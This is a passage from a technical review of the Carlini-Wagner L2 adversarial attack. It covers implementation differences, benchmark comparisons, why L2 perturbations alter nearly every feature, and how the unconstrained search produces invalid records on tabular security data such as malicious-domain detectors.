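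The rest of this paragraph is inferred from the code, not measured. A binary feature should start slowly but not stay stuck, because Adam compensates for small gradients. It needs about 650 of a run's 10,000 steps to move by 0.1. Progress can be even slower when c is at its starting value of 0.001, because the gradient can be smaller than the constant Adam adds to its divisor. This effect is gone by the time c is near 1. The gradients of the distance and misclassification terms are both multiplied by the same slope, so the flat region affects how quickly the search moves but not which interior point is best.

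Torchattacks should behave very differently. It limits the rescaled input to between −1 and 1, inclusive, and then takes the arctanh. A feature that starts at 0 or 1 gets an infinite w and a gradient of exactly zero, so Adam never moves it. If this reading is right, the Torchattacks version leaves every category in one-hot data unchanged, and the output categories are valid only because the attack could not change them. The reference code could return the same record with a category at 0.93. Two studies using "the Carlini-Wagner attack" could therefore disagree about how often it produces invalid categories without either having made a mistake.

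Torchattacks also runs only 50 steps by default, and it tries a single value of c because its developers judged searching over c too slow. Fifty steps of 0.01 in w can move a feature from 0.5 to about 0.73, but they would barely move one that starts near either end of its range, even if its w were finite.

### The original image results

Carlini and Wagner tested the finished attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST (the handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (the small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The L2 attack reached its target class every time, including on the defensively distilled networks. The table gives mean L2 distances for this attack and for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the L2 attack's results for the easiest target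 class.

| Network | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | Failed |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 | Failed |

The ImageNet figures for the easiest and hardest targets are approximate because Carlini and Wagner tried only a sample of 100 wrong classes. Trying all of them would have taken too long.

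According to the paper, the L0 and L2 attacks find changes 2 to 10 times smaller than those found by the best earlier attacks. In the table, the L2 changes are smaller by a factor of 5 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 3 on ImageNet, but only about 1.6 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 average for the easiest target also looks too small. That network misclassifies about a fifth of its test images before any attack, and the paper notes that such images need no change. If the average counts them as zeros, the mean for the remaining images is closer to 0.21.

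The MNIST distances are much smaller than those in the comparison of methods above, where the same loss gave 3.47 for a random target. The earlier numbers are close to the squares of these (1.76² is 3.10), so the comparison may use squared distances. If so, taking square roots would preserve the ranking of the methods but roughly halve the relative differences between them.

Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks, though it still takes no more than a few minutes for any image.

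### Where the attack stands now

Three years later, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony et al., 2019) described the attack as state of the art for small L2 perturbations but too slow for adversarial training, in which a network trains on fresh adversarial examples throughout. The paper introduced a faster alternative called DDN.

The most informative comparison since then, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), tested more than 100 implementations of 20 attacks, all with the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, it used the smallest perturbation found by any attack as the reference. It scored each attack by how close it came to that reference across all perturbation sizes. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the reference on every image.

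DDN ranked first among L2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Carlini-Wagner was outside the top five on both. The scores below compare five libraries' implementations of Carlini-Wagner with DDN on five CIFAR-10 networks. Each mean is the simple average of its row.

| Implementation | No defence | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with data augmentation | Mean |
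|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |

On the undefended network, a good implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack is only about two points behind DDN. Most of the gap between them comes from the network with a certified defence (one designed so that its robustness can be proved). The choice of library matters more than the choice between these two attacks, since the best Carlini-Wagner implementation is 17 points ahead of the worst but only 11 behind DDN. ART computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which doubles the backward passes and uses up the budget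 sooner. Torchattacks stops as soon as its loss rises between two checks, and on these networks it used between 163 and 553 of the roughly 1,000 steps available.

The budget puts the attack at a disadvantage. Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search over c into 2,000 passes, a two-hundredth of what Carlini and Wagner used for one start. The scores therefore measure how well the attack does on a modern compute budget, and it would probably come closer to the reference with its original settings.

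Newer attacks avoid most of that computation by not using c. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which keeps the perturbation within a certain radius, shrinks the radius whenever the example fools the network and expands it whenever it does not. A single run then replaces the whole search over c. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks also normalise or project the gradient, so that its size does not determine the size of the step, and adjust the step size as they go; few of them use Adam.

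In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues assembled six L2 attacks for their own benchmark but did not include Carlini-Wagner. They combined several of the six into an ensemble that used 4,000 passes per image in total, 1% of the number used by one original Carlini-Wagner start. On 13 networks not used to choose the combination, the ensemble averaged 98.8% on a similar measure.

Researchers still use the older attack as a reference point. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it alongside AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, and describes it as strong. That description is still reasonable for image classifiers, but the attack is no longer the best way to find the smallest L2 change. Neither benchmark covers tabular data, and the newer attacks they rank highest work within the same kind of box, with no constraints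 between features.

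## Why an L2 penalty changes almost every feature

The smallest L2 change that moves an input across a decision boundary usually alters every feature the network uses. This follows from the attack's objective, so a better optimiser or a longer run does not prevent it.

### The condition at the minimum

Write m for the logit margin. Until f reaches its floor, the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · m(x + δ), whose slope in feature i is 2δᵢ + c · ∂m/∂xᵢ. At a minimum inside the box, all of these slopes are zero, which gives

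δᵢ = −(c/2) · ∂m/∂xᵢ

where ∂m/∂xᵢ is the slope of the margin in feature i at the adversarial example. Each feature moves in whichever direction lowers the margin, by an amount proportional to its slope. It keeps its original value only if the slope is exactly zero.

In a trained network, the slope of the logits with respect to a feature is rarely exactly zero, because a feature usually reaches the logits along many paths whose contributions would have to cancel. Even a column that was 0 in every training record tends to have a nonzero slope. Its weights get no updates from the training data, so they keep their random starting values unless weight decay (a training penalty that shrinks all weights) removes them.

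With κ at zero, the minimum normally lies on the decision boundary, where the slope of f switches from that of the margin to zero. A minimum at such a kink only requires some mixture of the two slopes to balance the distance term, which adds a factor λ between 0 and 1:

δᵢ = −(λc/2) · ∂m/∂xᵢ

All features share the same λ, so their changes stay in the same proportions. In the four-feature detector, λc equals 0.4 whenever c is at least 0.4, so a larger c gave the same perturbation.

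The box constraint is the main reason an L2 optimum leaves a feature unchanged. If a feature starts at 0 and only lowering it would help the attack, it stays at 0. The box can also make other features move further. If the detector's first feature starts at 0.7, it can rise by only 0.3, so the other three changes nearly double and the optimum becomes (0.3, 0.743, 0.371, 0.186).

Stopping the search early does not produce a sparser result, because the first iteration already changes every feature with a nonzero gradient. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the steepest step under each norm: the rescaled gradient for L2, the signs of the gradient for L-infinity, and a change to a single coordinate for L1. Plain gradient descent takes the L2 step. Adam's first step is closer to the sign step, so it changes features with small gradients about as much as those with large ones.

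### A check on two patient records

In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere, so the L2 optimum should change the features in the same proportions for every record. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, attacked a logistic regression that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. They print six of the eight for two patients, before and after each attack. The table shows the changes made by the Carlini-Wagner attack and by DeepFool, with the ratio between the two patients:

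| Feature | C-W, patient 19 | C-W, patient 57 | Ratio | DeepFool, patient 19 | DeepFool, patient 57 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | +49.98 | +62.88 | 1.26 | +73.50 | +117.86 | 1.60 |
| Body mass index | +13.02 | +16.27 | 1.25 | +18.80 | +30.15 | 1.60 |
| Blood pressure | −4.07 | −5.16 | 1.27 | −5.79 | −9.29 | 1.60 |
| Skin thickness | +1.18 | +1.65 | 1.40 | +2.24 | +3.59 | 1.60 |
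| Insulin | −1.71 | −1.19 | 0.70 | −19.68 | −31.57 | 1.60 |
| Age | +0.32 | +0.24 | 0.75 | +8.69 | +13.93 | 1.60 |

DeepFool's changes match the prediction exactly, although they were larger than necessary, since the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the model with smaller ones. The Carlini-Wagner changes match the prediction for glucose, body mass index and blood pressure, but not for insulin, age or skin thickness. The attack had probably not finished moving insulin and age, because both start near the bottom of their ranges, where the tanh substitution slows the search, and He and colleagues allowed only ten iterations for each value of c. This does not explain why skin thickness also differs somewhat from the prediction.

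### Many small changes or one large one

The L2 penalty squares each feature's change, so the first small change to any feature adds very little to the penalty. Moving one feature by 1 adds 1 to the squared distance, while moving ten features by 0.1 each adds only 0.1.

Suppose an attack on the four-feature detector reaches the boundary by raising only the first feature, by 0.95. Raising the fourth feature by 0.01 as well adds 0.0001 to the squared distance. It also lowers the margin by 0.005, so the first feature can drop back by 0.0017, which reduces the squared distance by 0.0032. That reduction is about 32 times the increase, even though the fourth feature has only a sixth of the first one's weight. Under the L1 norm, the same change adds 0.01 and removes only 0.0017, so it increases the distance.

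*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general solution for a linear margin. The shortest Lp step to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to |wᵢ|^(q−1), where w holds the weights and q = p/(p − 1). For the detector's weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, this gives:

| Norm minimised | Changes to the four features | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
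| L1 | (0.95, 0, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lp with p = 1.1 | (0.939, 0.016, 0.00002, 0.00000002) | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| L2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.3 | 0.755 | 0.6 |
| L-infinity | (0.438, 0.438, 0.438, 0.438) | 1.754 | 0.877 | 0.438 |

Minimizing an Lp norm with p above 1 changes all four features, even if only slightly. Only the L1 norm can leave some features exactly unchanged, and it doesn't always do so. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that if several features tie for the largest weight, any split of the change among them is equally short under L1. The box constraint can also spread an L1 change across features. If the first feature starts at 0.3, it can rise by only 0.7 before reaching 1, so the second has to rise by 0.375 to cover the rest.

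Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack penalizes changes above a threshold, which it lowers in stages. Changes below the threshold add nothing to the penalty, so it does not keep features at their original values either.

### How many features changed?

The number of features an L2 attack changes depends on how large a difference counts as a change. He et al. count any difference, so a rise in patient 57's age from 23 to 23.24 counts the same as a rise in glucose from 74 to 136.88. If the clinic stores age in whole years, rounding restores the original value. In the detector's L2 optimum, four features count as changed at zero tolerance, three at a tolerance of 0.15 and two at 0.3.

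With a tolerance of zero, even a feature that the attack never moves can count as changed. The reference code shrinks its inputs very slightly, so such a feature should differ from its original value by up to 0.00000025.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rounded adversarial images to 256 levels before counting the changed pixels. They used two target classes per image, which accounts for the ranges here:

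| Dataset | Pixels changed, L2 attack | Largest change, L2 attack | Pixels changed, L0 attack | Largest change, L0 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44% | 0.66–0.73 | 5–6% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77–86% | 0.03–0.04 | 2% | 0.65–0.71 |
| ImageNet | 32–54% | 0.02–0.03 | 0.3–0.5% | 0.90–0.92 |

The attacks were tuned to produce high-confidence examples, which need larger changes than examples made with the default settings. The L2 attack still left more than half of the MNIST pixels unchanged, probably mostly because of the box constraint, which keeps pixel values within the valid range. The fast gradient sign method, which tries to move every pixel by the same amount, changed only 56% of MNIST pixels in the same study, even though its step of about 0.3 was too large for rounding to remove. Most of the unchanged pixels were presumably black background pixels that the attack would have darkened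 further.

Rounding matters more on ImageNet, where the shorter of the two average L2 perturbations, spread evenly, would move each colour value by 0.44 of a level, which rounds to zero. But DeepFool changed 98% of the pixels with perturbations of about the same length, so rounding cannot be the whole explanation.

### What a change costs in a table

An attacker can change every pixel in a photograph by saving a new file, and a viewer is unlikely to notice a change of half a brightness level. A table has far fewer features, so each one has to change more. The attack raised Patient 19's body mass index from 30.2 to 43.2, which moves the patient from mild to severe obesity. He et al. argue that people notice altered fields more easily in a table, so attacks should alter as few as possible. They did not test this on human reviewers.

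Each altered field may also require a separate action, though the number of fields is only a rough guide to the effort. One extra network connection changes several fields at once, while a single field can be very hard to change. In one of Chernikova and Oprea's adversarial examples, a domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years.

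The choice of units affects which features the attack changes most. Suppose an analyst rescales the detector's fourth feature over a range ten times as wide, perhaps because of one extreme value in the training data. One new unit covers ten old ones, so the weight rises from 0.5 to 5, although the detector's predictions stay the same. The L2 optimum becomes (0.22, 0.15, 0.07, 0.37), which moves the fourth feature by 3.65 in the old units instead of 0.1. The L1 optimum switches from changing the first feature to changing the fourth. Widening a feature's range by a factor of k multiplies its L2 change in the original units by k², relative to the other features.

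Some researchers try to make the units comparable. He et al. divide each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation when they measure how much an attack disturbs features that vary little. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) gives each feature's change its own weight in an L1 objective.

An L2 objective can also penalize changes to some features more than others, but this does not make the solution sparse. If the penalty on squared changes to the detector's first feature is four times as large, the optimum is (0.285, 0.76, 0.38, 0.19). The first feature moves less than half as far as before, but all four features still change.

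### Sparse versions of the attack

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack gets a sparse result by running the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of f to estimate how much that pixel contributed. It then freezes the pixel that contributed least and runs the L2 attack again on the rest, starting from the previous solution. The L0 attack stops when the L2 attack fails, and returns the last successful result. The printed formula would freeze the most useful pixel, because the product is negative for pixels that help, but the intention is clear from the explanation beside it.

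On the detector, the procedure goes like this:

| Features allowed to change | L2 optimum | Length |
|---|---|---|
| All four | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.755 |
| First three | (0.611, 0.407, 0.204, 0) | 0.762 |
| First two | (0.658, 0.438, 0, 0) | 0.790 |
| First only | (0.95, 0, 0, 0) | 0.950 |

Freezing the fourth feature makes the perturbation 0.9% longer, and freezing the third as well makes it less than 5% longer than the original. The L2 attack changes both features even though this shortens the perturbation very little.

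For a random target class, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 of the 784 pixels on MNIST, 13 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10 and 410 of 89,401 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner found that a simpler rule, which freezes the pixel with the smallest change regardless of its slope, left 1.5 times as many pixels altered. Neither rule guarantees the smallest possible set of altered pixels, because the attack never unfreezes a pixel.

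Elastic-net attacks get sparsity from the objective instead. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · f(x + δ)

Setting β to zero gives back the L2 attack. With a positive β, the first small change to a feature is no longer free, and the condition at the minimum becomes

|δᵢ| = max(0, (λc · |∂m/∂xᵢ| − β) / 2)

A feature now stays unchanged unless its slope is steep enough to overcome β. In the detector, the attack stops changing the fourth feature when β reaches about 0.26, the third at about 0.71 and the second at 3.8. At β = 1, the optimum is (0.735, 0.323, 0, 0).

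To leave some features exactly unchanged, Chen and colleagues follow each gradient step with a shrinkage step, which resets any feature within β of its original value to that value and moves every other feature back toward its original value by β. On ImageNet, the version of their attack that selects for the smallest L1 norm had an average L1 norm of 40.9, compared with 232.2 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its average L2 norm was higher, at 1.598 compared with 0.705, and so was its largest single change, at 0.293 compared with 0.03. They do not report how many pixels changed.

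They also tried keeping the tanh substitution and Adam, and concluded that these do not work with an L1 term. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 barely changed the average L1 norm with the substitution (22.46 to 22.27), but cut it from 22.63 to 13.56 with the shrinkage step. The comparison may be unfair because the printed algorithm shrinks by the full β, whereas the correct amount for a gradient step of size 0.01 on the objective is 0.01 × β. This makes the algorithm's L1 penalty at least 100 times as strong as the one used with the substitution.

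### Sparsity and feature constraints

An attack can break a rule that the original record obeyed only if it changes at least one of the features in that rule. If a table has 30 features and a rule relates three of them, an attack that changes three features at random has a 72% chance of leaving all of the rule's features unchanged, while one that changes 29 features always changes some of them.

Changing fewer of the features in a rule does not by itself help satisfy the rule. Suppose the detector's first feature has to equal the sum of the second and third. The L1 optimum raises the first feature by 0.95 and leaves the other two alone, which breaks the rule. The L2 optimum raises the first by 0.6 and the others by 0.4 and 0.2, so the rule still holds, but only because the weights happen to follow the same pattern (3 = 2 + 1). If the third weight were 1.5, the L2 optimum would break the rule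 too.

Under some constraints, changing only one feature, the sparsest possible change, is always invalid. If a set of fractions must have a fixed total, changing one of them by any amount breaks that total. Switching between one-hot categories requires changing two features.

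## How an unrestricted search breaks feature constraints

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack enforces only the box constraint. It therefore searches the whole box, which Chernikova and Oprea call the enlarged feature space, although real records occupy only part of it.

### Searching a larger set

Let d_box be the distance from the original record to the nearest misclassified vector anywhere in the box, and d_feasible the distance to the nearest feasible example. Every feasible example also lies in the box, so

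d_box ≤ d_feasible

A successful attack puts an upper limit on d_box but not on d_feasible. The nearest feasible example could be slightly further away or much further away, or it might not exist. A failed exhaustive search would put a lower limit on both distances, because if the box has no misclassified vector within distance 5, it has no feasible example within distance 5 either. Gradient descent is not exhaustive, so a failed attack does not establish either limit.

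At small distances, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled Chernikova and Oprea's malicious-domain classifier slightly less often than their own attack, which respects the constraints. The Carlini-Wagner attack can also use vectors that break the constraints, so an exact search would have done at least as well as theirs. Its runs must therefore have missed some of the nearest vectors that fool the classifier.

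The feasible share of the box depends on the constraints. Three values drawn at random from the same range satisfy minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum one time in six. A count from 0 to 20 has only 21 valid values in a continuous interval. Four fractions that must sum to 1 lie on a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional box. The slice has no four-dimensional volume, so a random point in the box has zero probability of landing on it.

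### Ranges, immutable features and whole numbers

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) sorts feature constraints into immutability, boundaries, type and relations between features. The Carlini-Wagner attack handles only the boundaries, using the tanh substitution to keep every feature in range, provided the user supplies the right limits. A fixed range can still be too wide when a feature's valid limit depends on another feature. For example, a host name can have 60 characters in general, but not inside a URL of 40 characters.

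The attack does not distinguish immutable features from mutable ones, so it changes any feature with a nonzero gradient. In the domain classifier, Chernikova and Oprea treat 58 of the 89 features as immutable because an attacker would struggle to change them. The usual remedy is a mask that sets the gradient of those features to zero. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses one to freeze pixels. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that freezing features also shrinks the search space and may weaken the attack, so a mask that covers too many features can make a model look safer than it is.

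A mask doesn't help with features that can change in only one direction. Chernikova and Oprea assume that an attacker can add events to a log but cannot delete any, so a count of connections can rise but never fall. But the L2 attack lowers a count whenever doing so reduces the margin.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their formulation does not capture the requirement for whole numbers. The attack can therefore return a fractional count, such as the 233.56 connections in one of Chernikova and Oprea's examples. Rounding fixes the count but, as with pixels, may make the attack fail. A positive κ leaves some room for rounding.

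Binary features are harder to round because their valid values are far apart. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a feature that records whether a web page uses the "mailto" function. An attack might set it to 0.5, but only 0 and 1 are valid.

### One-hot categories

Suppose a record's protocol is TCP, encoded as (1, 0, 0), and the logit margin has slopes of 2, −1 and 0.5 in the TCP, UDP and ICMP columns. The L2 optimum changes each column in proportion to its slope, so it might lower the TCP column by 0.1 and raise the UDP column by 0.05. Lowering the ICMP column would also help, but it is already at its minimum of 0. The result is (0.9, 0.05, 0), which has two fractional entries and sums to 0.95.

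A real switch from TCP to UDP would lower the margin by 3 and add 2 to the squared distance. The fractional change lowers the margin by 0.25 and adds only 0.0125. This is a twelfth of the margin reduction for 1/160 of the added squared distance, so minimizing the attack's objective tends to produce small changes to categories, with the rest of the reduction coming from other features.

The 2021 review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* lists fractional binary values and multiple active categories as flaws that the Carlini-Wagner attack shares with the fast gradient sign method. The formulas only partly support this, because the fast gradient sign method moves every column by the same amount, while the L2 attack raises an inactive column only if that lowers the margin. Whether the flaws appear also depends on the implementation, since some implementations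 cannot move one-hot columns at all.

The way a study checks validity also affects the result. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) rounds binary features before checking an example, so (0.9, 0.05, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0) and passes. The rounded record has its original protocol, so any remaining evasion has to come from other features.

Categories can also depend on one another. Grini and colleagues allow TCP with services such as SSH, and UDP with services such as NTP. A TCP record using SSH that switches to UDP must therefore also change its service. Changing both the protocol and the service changes four columns by 1 each, which adds 4 to the squared distance.

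### Inequalities

Whether a record still satisfies an inequality after the attack depends on the slack, which is how far the original record is from the limit. One connection in Chernikova and Oprea's work sends 112,404 bytes in 87 packets, an average of 1,292 bytes per packet. The limit is 1,500 bytes per packet, so the connection could send another 18,096 bytes without more packets. If the attack leaves the packet count unchanged, the record stays valid when the attack adds 10,000 bytes but becomes invalid when it adds 20,000.

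A rule that caps the weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ still holds if the attack raises the sum by no more than the original gap between the sum and its cap. Small perturbations therefore often preserve inequalities, even though the attack doesn't enforce them. Dense perturbations, which change many features at once, are more likely to break rules that involve many features. A malware dataset used by Simonetto and colleagues has a rule that the number of listed imports (outside functions a program calls) must be less than the program's total number of imports. If 1,000 of the columns for listed imports each rose by 0.01, their sum would rise by 10.

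When only one computer contacts a domain, the minimum, average and maximum taken over computers must be equal. Raising or lowering the average alone therefore breaks the rule minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum. A change that satisfies this rule is still infeasible if it makes the three values differ while there is only one computer.

### Equalities

A linear equality has the form a·x = b, where a·x is short for a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. For fractions that sum to 1, every entry of a is 1 and b is 1. For a total that equals the sum of two parts, a is (1, −1, −1) and b is 0.

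Let g be the gradient of the logit margin at the adversarial example. If no feature has reached the end of its range, the attack returns a perturbation δ = −(λc/2)·g. The original record satisfies a·x = b, so the altered record misses the equality by

a·(x + δ) − b = a·δ = −(λc/2)(a·g)

If the attack moves the record at all, λc is positive, and the equality still holds only if a·g = 0. The vectors that satisfy the equality form a flat surface perpendicular to a, so this condition means that the gradient is parallel to the surface. In the four-feature detector, the first feature remained equal to the sum of the second and third because the weights happened to meet this condition (3 − 2 − 1 = 0).

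Equalities are harder to preserve than other rules because they leave no slack. The attack keeps each feature within its range automatically and may happen to satisfy an inequality, but the gradient almost always has a component that moves the example off the surface where an equality holds. A smaller perturbation reduces the violation but does not remove it.

Nonlinear equalities are harder still because their surfaces curve, so even a step that starts out along the surface leaves it as the step gets longer. Suppose a computer opens three connections and sends 1,200 bytes, an average of 400 per connection. If we add one connection and raise the average by 100 bytes, a linear approximation of total = count × average at this record adds 400 + 300 = 700 bytes, for a total of 1,900. But four connections that average 500 bytes have a total of 2,000, so the approximation is 100 bytes too low.

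### Fractions that must sum to one

Chernikova and Oprea's feasible set of fractions, (0.20, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34), shows how an attack can break an equality when a feasible evasion exists nearby. Suppose a detector has a starting margin of 0.14 and weights of −3, −2, 1 and 0, so that

margin = 0.14 − 3δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃

The squared length of the weight vector is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The shortest step to the boundary is therefore 0.14/14 = 0.01 times the weights with their signs reversed, or (0.03, 0.02, −0.01, 0). The attack returns (0.23, 0.15, 0.32, 0.34). The entries are all valid fractions, but they sum to 1.04.

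To keep the sum at 1, the four changes must add up to zero. Subtracting the average weight, −1, from each weight removes the component across the surface and leaves (−2, −1, 2, 1), with a squared length of 10. The shortest feasible step is then 0.014 times these numbers with their signs reversed:

(0.028, 0.014, −0.028, −0.014)

The new fractions are (0.228, 0.144, 0.302, 0.326), which sum to 1 and lie on the decision boundary. The step is 0.0443 long, compared with 0.0374 for the infeasible step, so the feasible evasion is only 18% further away. An analyst would therefore be wrong to call the detector safe because the attack's output was infeasible.

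Whether the attack breaks the rule can depend on something that has no effect on real records. Since real fractions always sum to 1, adding 1 to every weight and subtracting 1 from the detector's constant term leaves its output unchanged for every real record. The table compares versions of the detector that differ only in this way:

| Added to each weight | Weights | Distance moved by the attack | Sum of returned fractions | Distance to nearest feasible evasion |
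|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3, −2, 1, 0) | 0.0374 | 1.04 | 0.0443 |
| 1 | (−2, −1, 2, 1) | 0.0443 | 1 | 0.0443 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 4, 3) | 0.0275 | 0.957 | 0.0443 |
| 100 | (97, 98, 101, 100) | 0.0007 | 0.9986 | 0.0443 |

All four versions are equally vulnerable to a real attacker. On the second version, the unmodified L2 attack finds the nearest feasible evasion even though its search does not include the rule. On the last, it evades the detector with an infeasible change about 63 times smaller than the smallest feasible change that would work.

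These versions fit the training records equally well because the records don't vary in the direction across the surface. The final weights depend on their starting values and on details such as weight decay. If weight decay applies to the weights but not to the constant term, it should favour the second version, which has the smallest weights.

The last row also shows a problem with checking equalities. Fractions in real data, when rounded to two decimal places, can sum to 0.99 or 1.01, so a checker has to allow some error. A checker with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept this output, even though the detector was fooled only because the sum had changed.

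The nearest feasible evasion can be much farther from the original input than the infeasible one. If the detector's weights are (−3, −2, −1, −2), it is three times as far away. If they are (−1, −1, −1, −1), no feasible evasion exists, because the margin depends only on the sum of the fractions, which the constraint fixes. The attack still succeeds on this detector by raising every fraction by 0.035.

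### Several rules at once

Each extra equality constraint adds a direction in which the gradient must have no component. Chernikova and Oprea's domain classifier has a group of eight features for the result codes of web connections: four counts and four fractions. In a fuller version of their paper, they specify that the counts must add up to the total number of connections and the fractions must sum to 1. Each fraction must also equal its count divided by the total.

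Together with the total, this makes nine features and five independent equalities. (The fractions sum to 1 automatically if the other rules hold.) The four counts determine the other five features, but the L2 attack treats all nine as independent.

Suppose a domain has ten connections, with result-code counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1. If an attacker adds ten more connections with the first result code, the counts become 16, 2, 1 and 1, and the fractions go from (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05). Adding these connections changes six of the nine features, as well as the average number of connections per computer, which belongs to a different group.

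Violations of inequalities compound too, although slack makes this less severe. If each of ten rules held in 90% of adversarial examples, independently of the others, all ten would hold in only 35%. Simonetto and colleagues found 360 relations in their botnet features. With that many rules, even a 99% chance of satisfying each one would leave under 3% of examples valid. These figures are only a rough guide, because real rules share features and so their violations are not independent.

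Rules can also combine with immutable features to fix a feature that a mask lists as changeable. For example, if an attacker can change neither the total nor the count, the average is fixed as well.

### Three causes of infeasible examples

Chernikova and Oprea write that the attack modifies almost all features because it works in L2 norms "without any restriction in feature space". This combines three separate properties of the attack: it minimises the L2 norm, it may change any feature, and its objective contains no relations between features. The fractions example makes it possible to change one property at a time:

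| Version of the attack | Perturbation | Fractions changed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.03, 0.02, −0.01, 0) | 3 | 1.04 |
| L1 norm instead of L2 | (0.047, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.047 |
| Only the first two fractions may change | (0.032, 0.022, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.054 |
| Sum must stay at 1 | (0.028, 0.014, −0.028, −0.014) | 4 | 1 |
| L1 norm, and sum must stay at 1 | (0.035, 0, −0.035, 0) | 2 | 1 |

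Switching to the L1 norm makes the perturbation sparse but increases the error in the sum. Limiting which fractions may change increases the error further. Adding the sum rule to the search removes the error, although the perturbation then changes all four fractions. The attack changes so many features because it uses the L2 norm, but an L2 attack can return feasible examples if its search includes the relations that the features must satisfy.

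Studies of network traffic argue that sparse attacks, which change few features, can also produce invalid records. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) concludes that two such attacks, one of which alters only a single pixel, could help preserve the structure of tabular data but cannot guarantee valid records, because they ignore constraints. *SoK* (2023), a survey, adds that the few new values may be incompatible with the unchanged features.

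In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments, the projected gradient descent attack already used a mask, computing gradients only for features the attacker could change, but it produced no valid botnet or loan examples. When they added a penalty for broken relations and a repair step, the attack found valid examples for 61.68% of the loan applications, but still for none of the botnet records. Only 9.85% of the loan applications yielded a valid example that also fooled the network, whereas a different search found such examples for 97.48% of the applications on the same network. The missing relations were therefore a major cause of the infeasible output, but adding the penalty and repair step was not enough to find most of the feasible evasions.

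Chernikova and Oprea's comparison separates the causes less clearly. Their own attacks changed four features on average, whereas Carlini-Wagner changed almost all of them. Respecting the constraints is not the only reason for this difference, because their method also picks the feature with the steepest gradient, updates it along with any features that depend on it, and stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the example. That procedure would tend to change few features even on data with no relations between features.

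## Measured validity of Carlini-Wagner examples on constrained data

Two studies that ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on security data seem to disagree about whether its examples are valid. Chernikova and Oprea found them infeasible, while Grini and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner had the lowest share of invalid examples among the seven attacks they tested. Much of the disagreement comes from the rules they checked, because only Chernikova and Oprea tested totals and averages.

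### The malicious-domain study

Chernikova and Oprea built a classifier that predicts whether a web domain is malicious from 89 features, most of which describe how computers inside a company communicate with it. The data came from logs at the border of a network with more than 100,000 computers and covered 227,033 domains, 1,730 of them malicious. For the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,230 malicious domains and as many benign ones. The trained network recognised 412 of the 500 malicious domains kept for testing, and they used the attacks to try to make it classify those 412 as benign.

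They judged that an attacker could change 31 of the 89 features. Eleven of these, such as the length of the domain name, can change independently. The other 20 fall into four families of interdependent features: connections, bytes, types of web request and result codes.

The table compares the Carlini-Wagner attack with two of the paper's own attacks, which respect the constraints. The projected attack lowers the "malicious" logit within a fixed distance, while the penalty attack uses almost the same objective as Carlini-Wagner.

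| Attack | Respects constraints | Success at distance 20 | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | No | 98% | Almost all |
| Projected | Yes | 98.3% | 4 on average |
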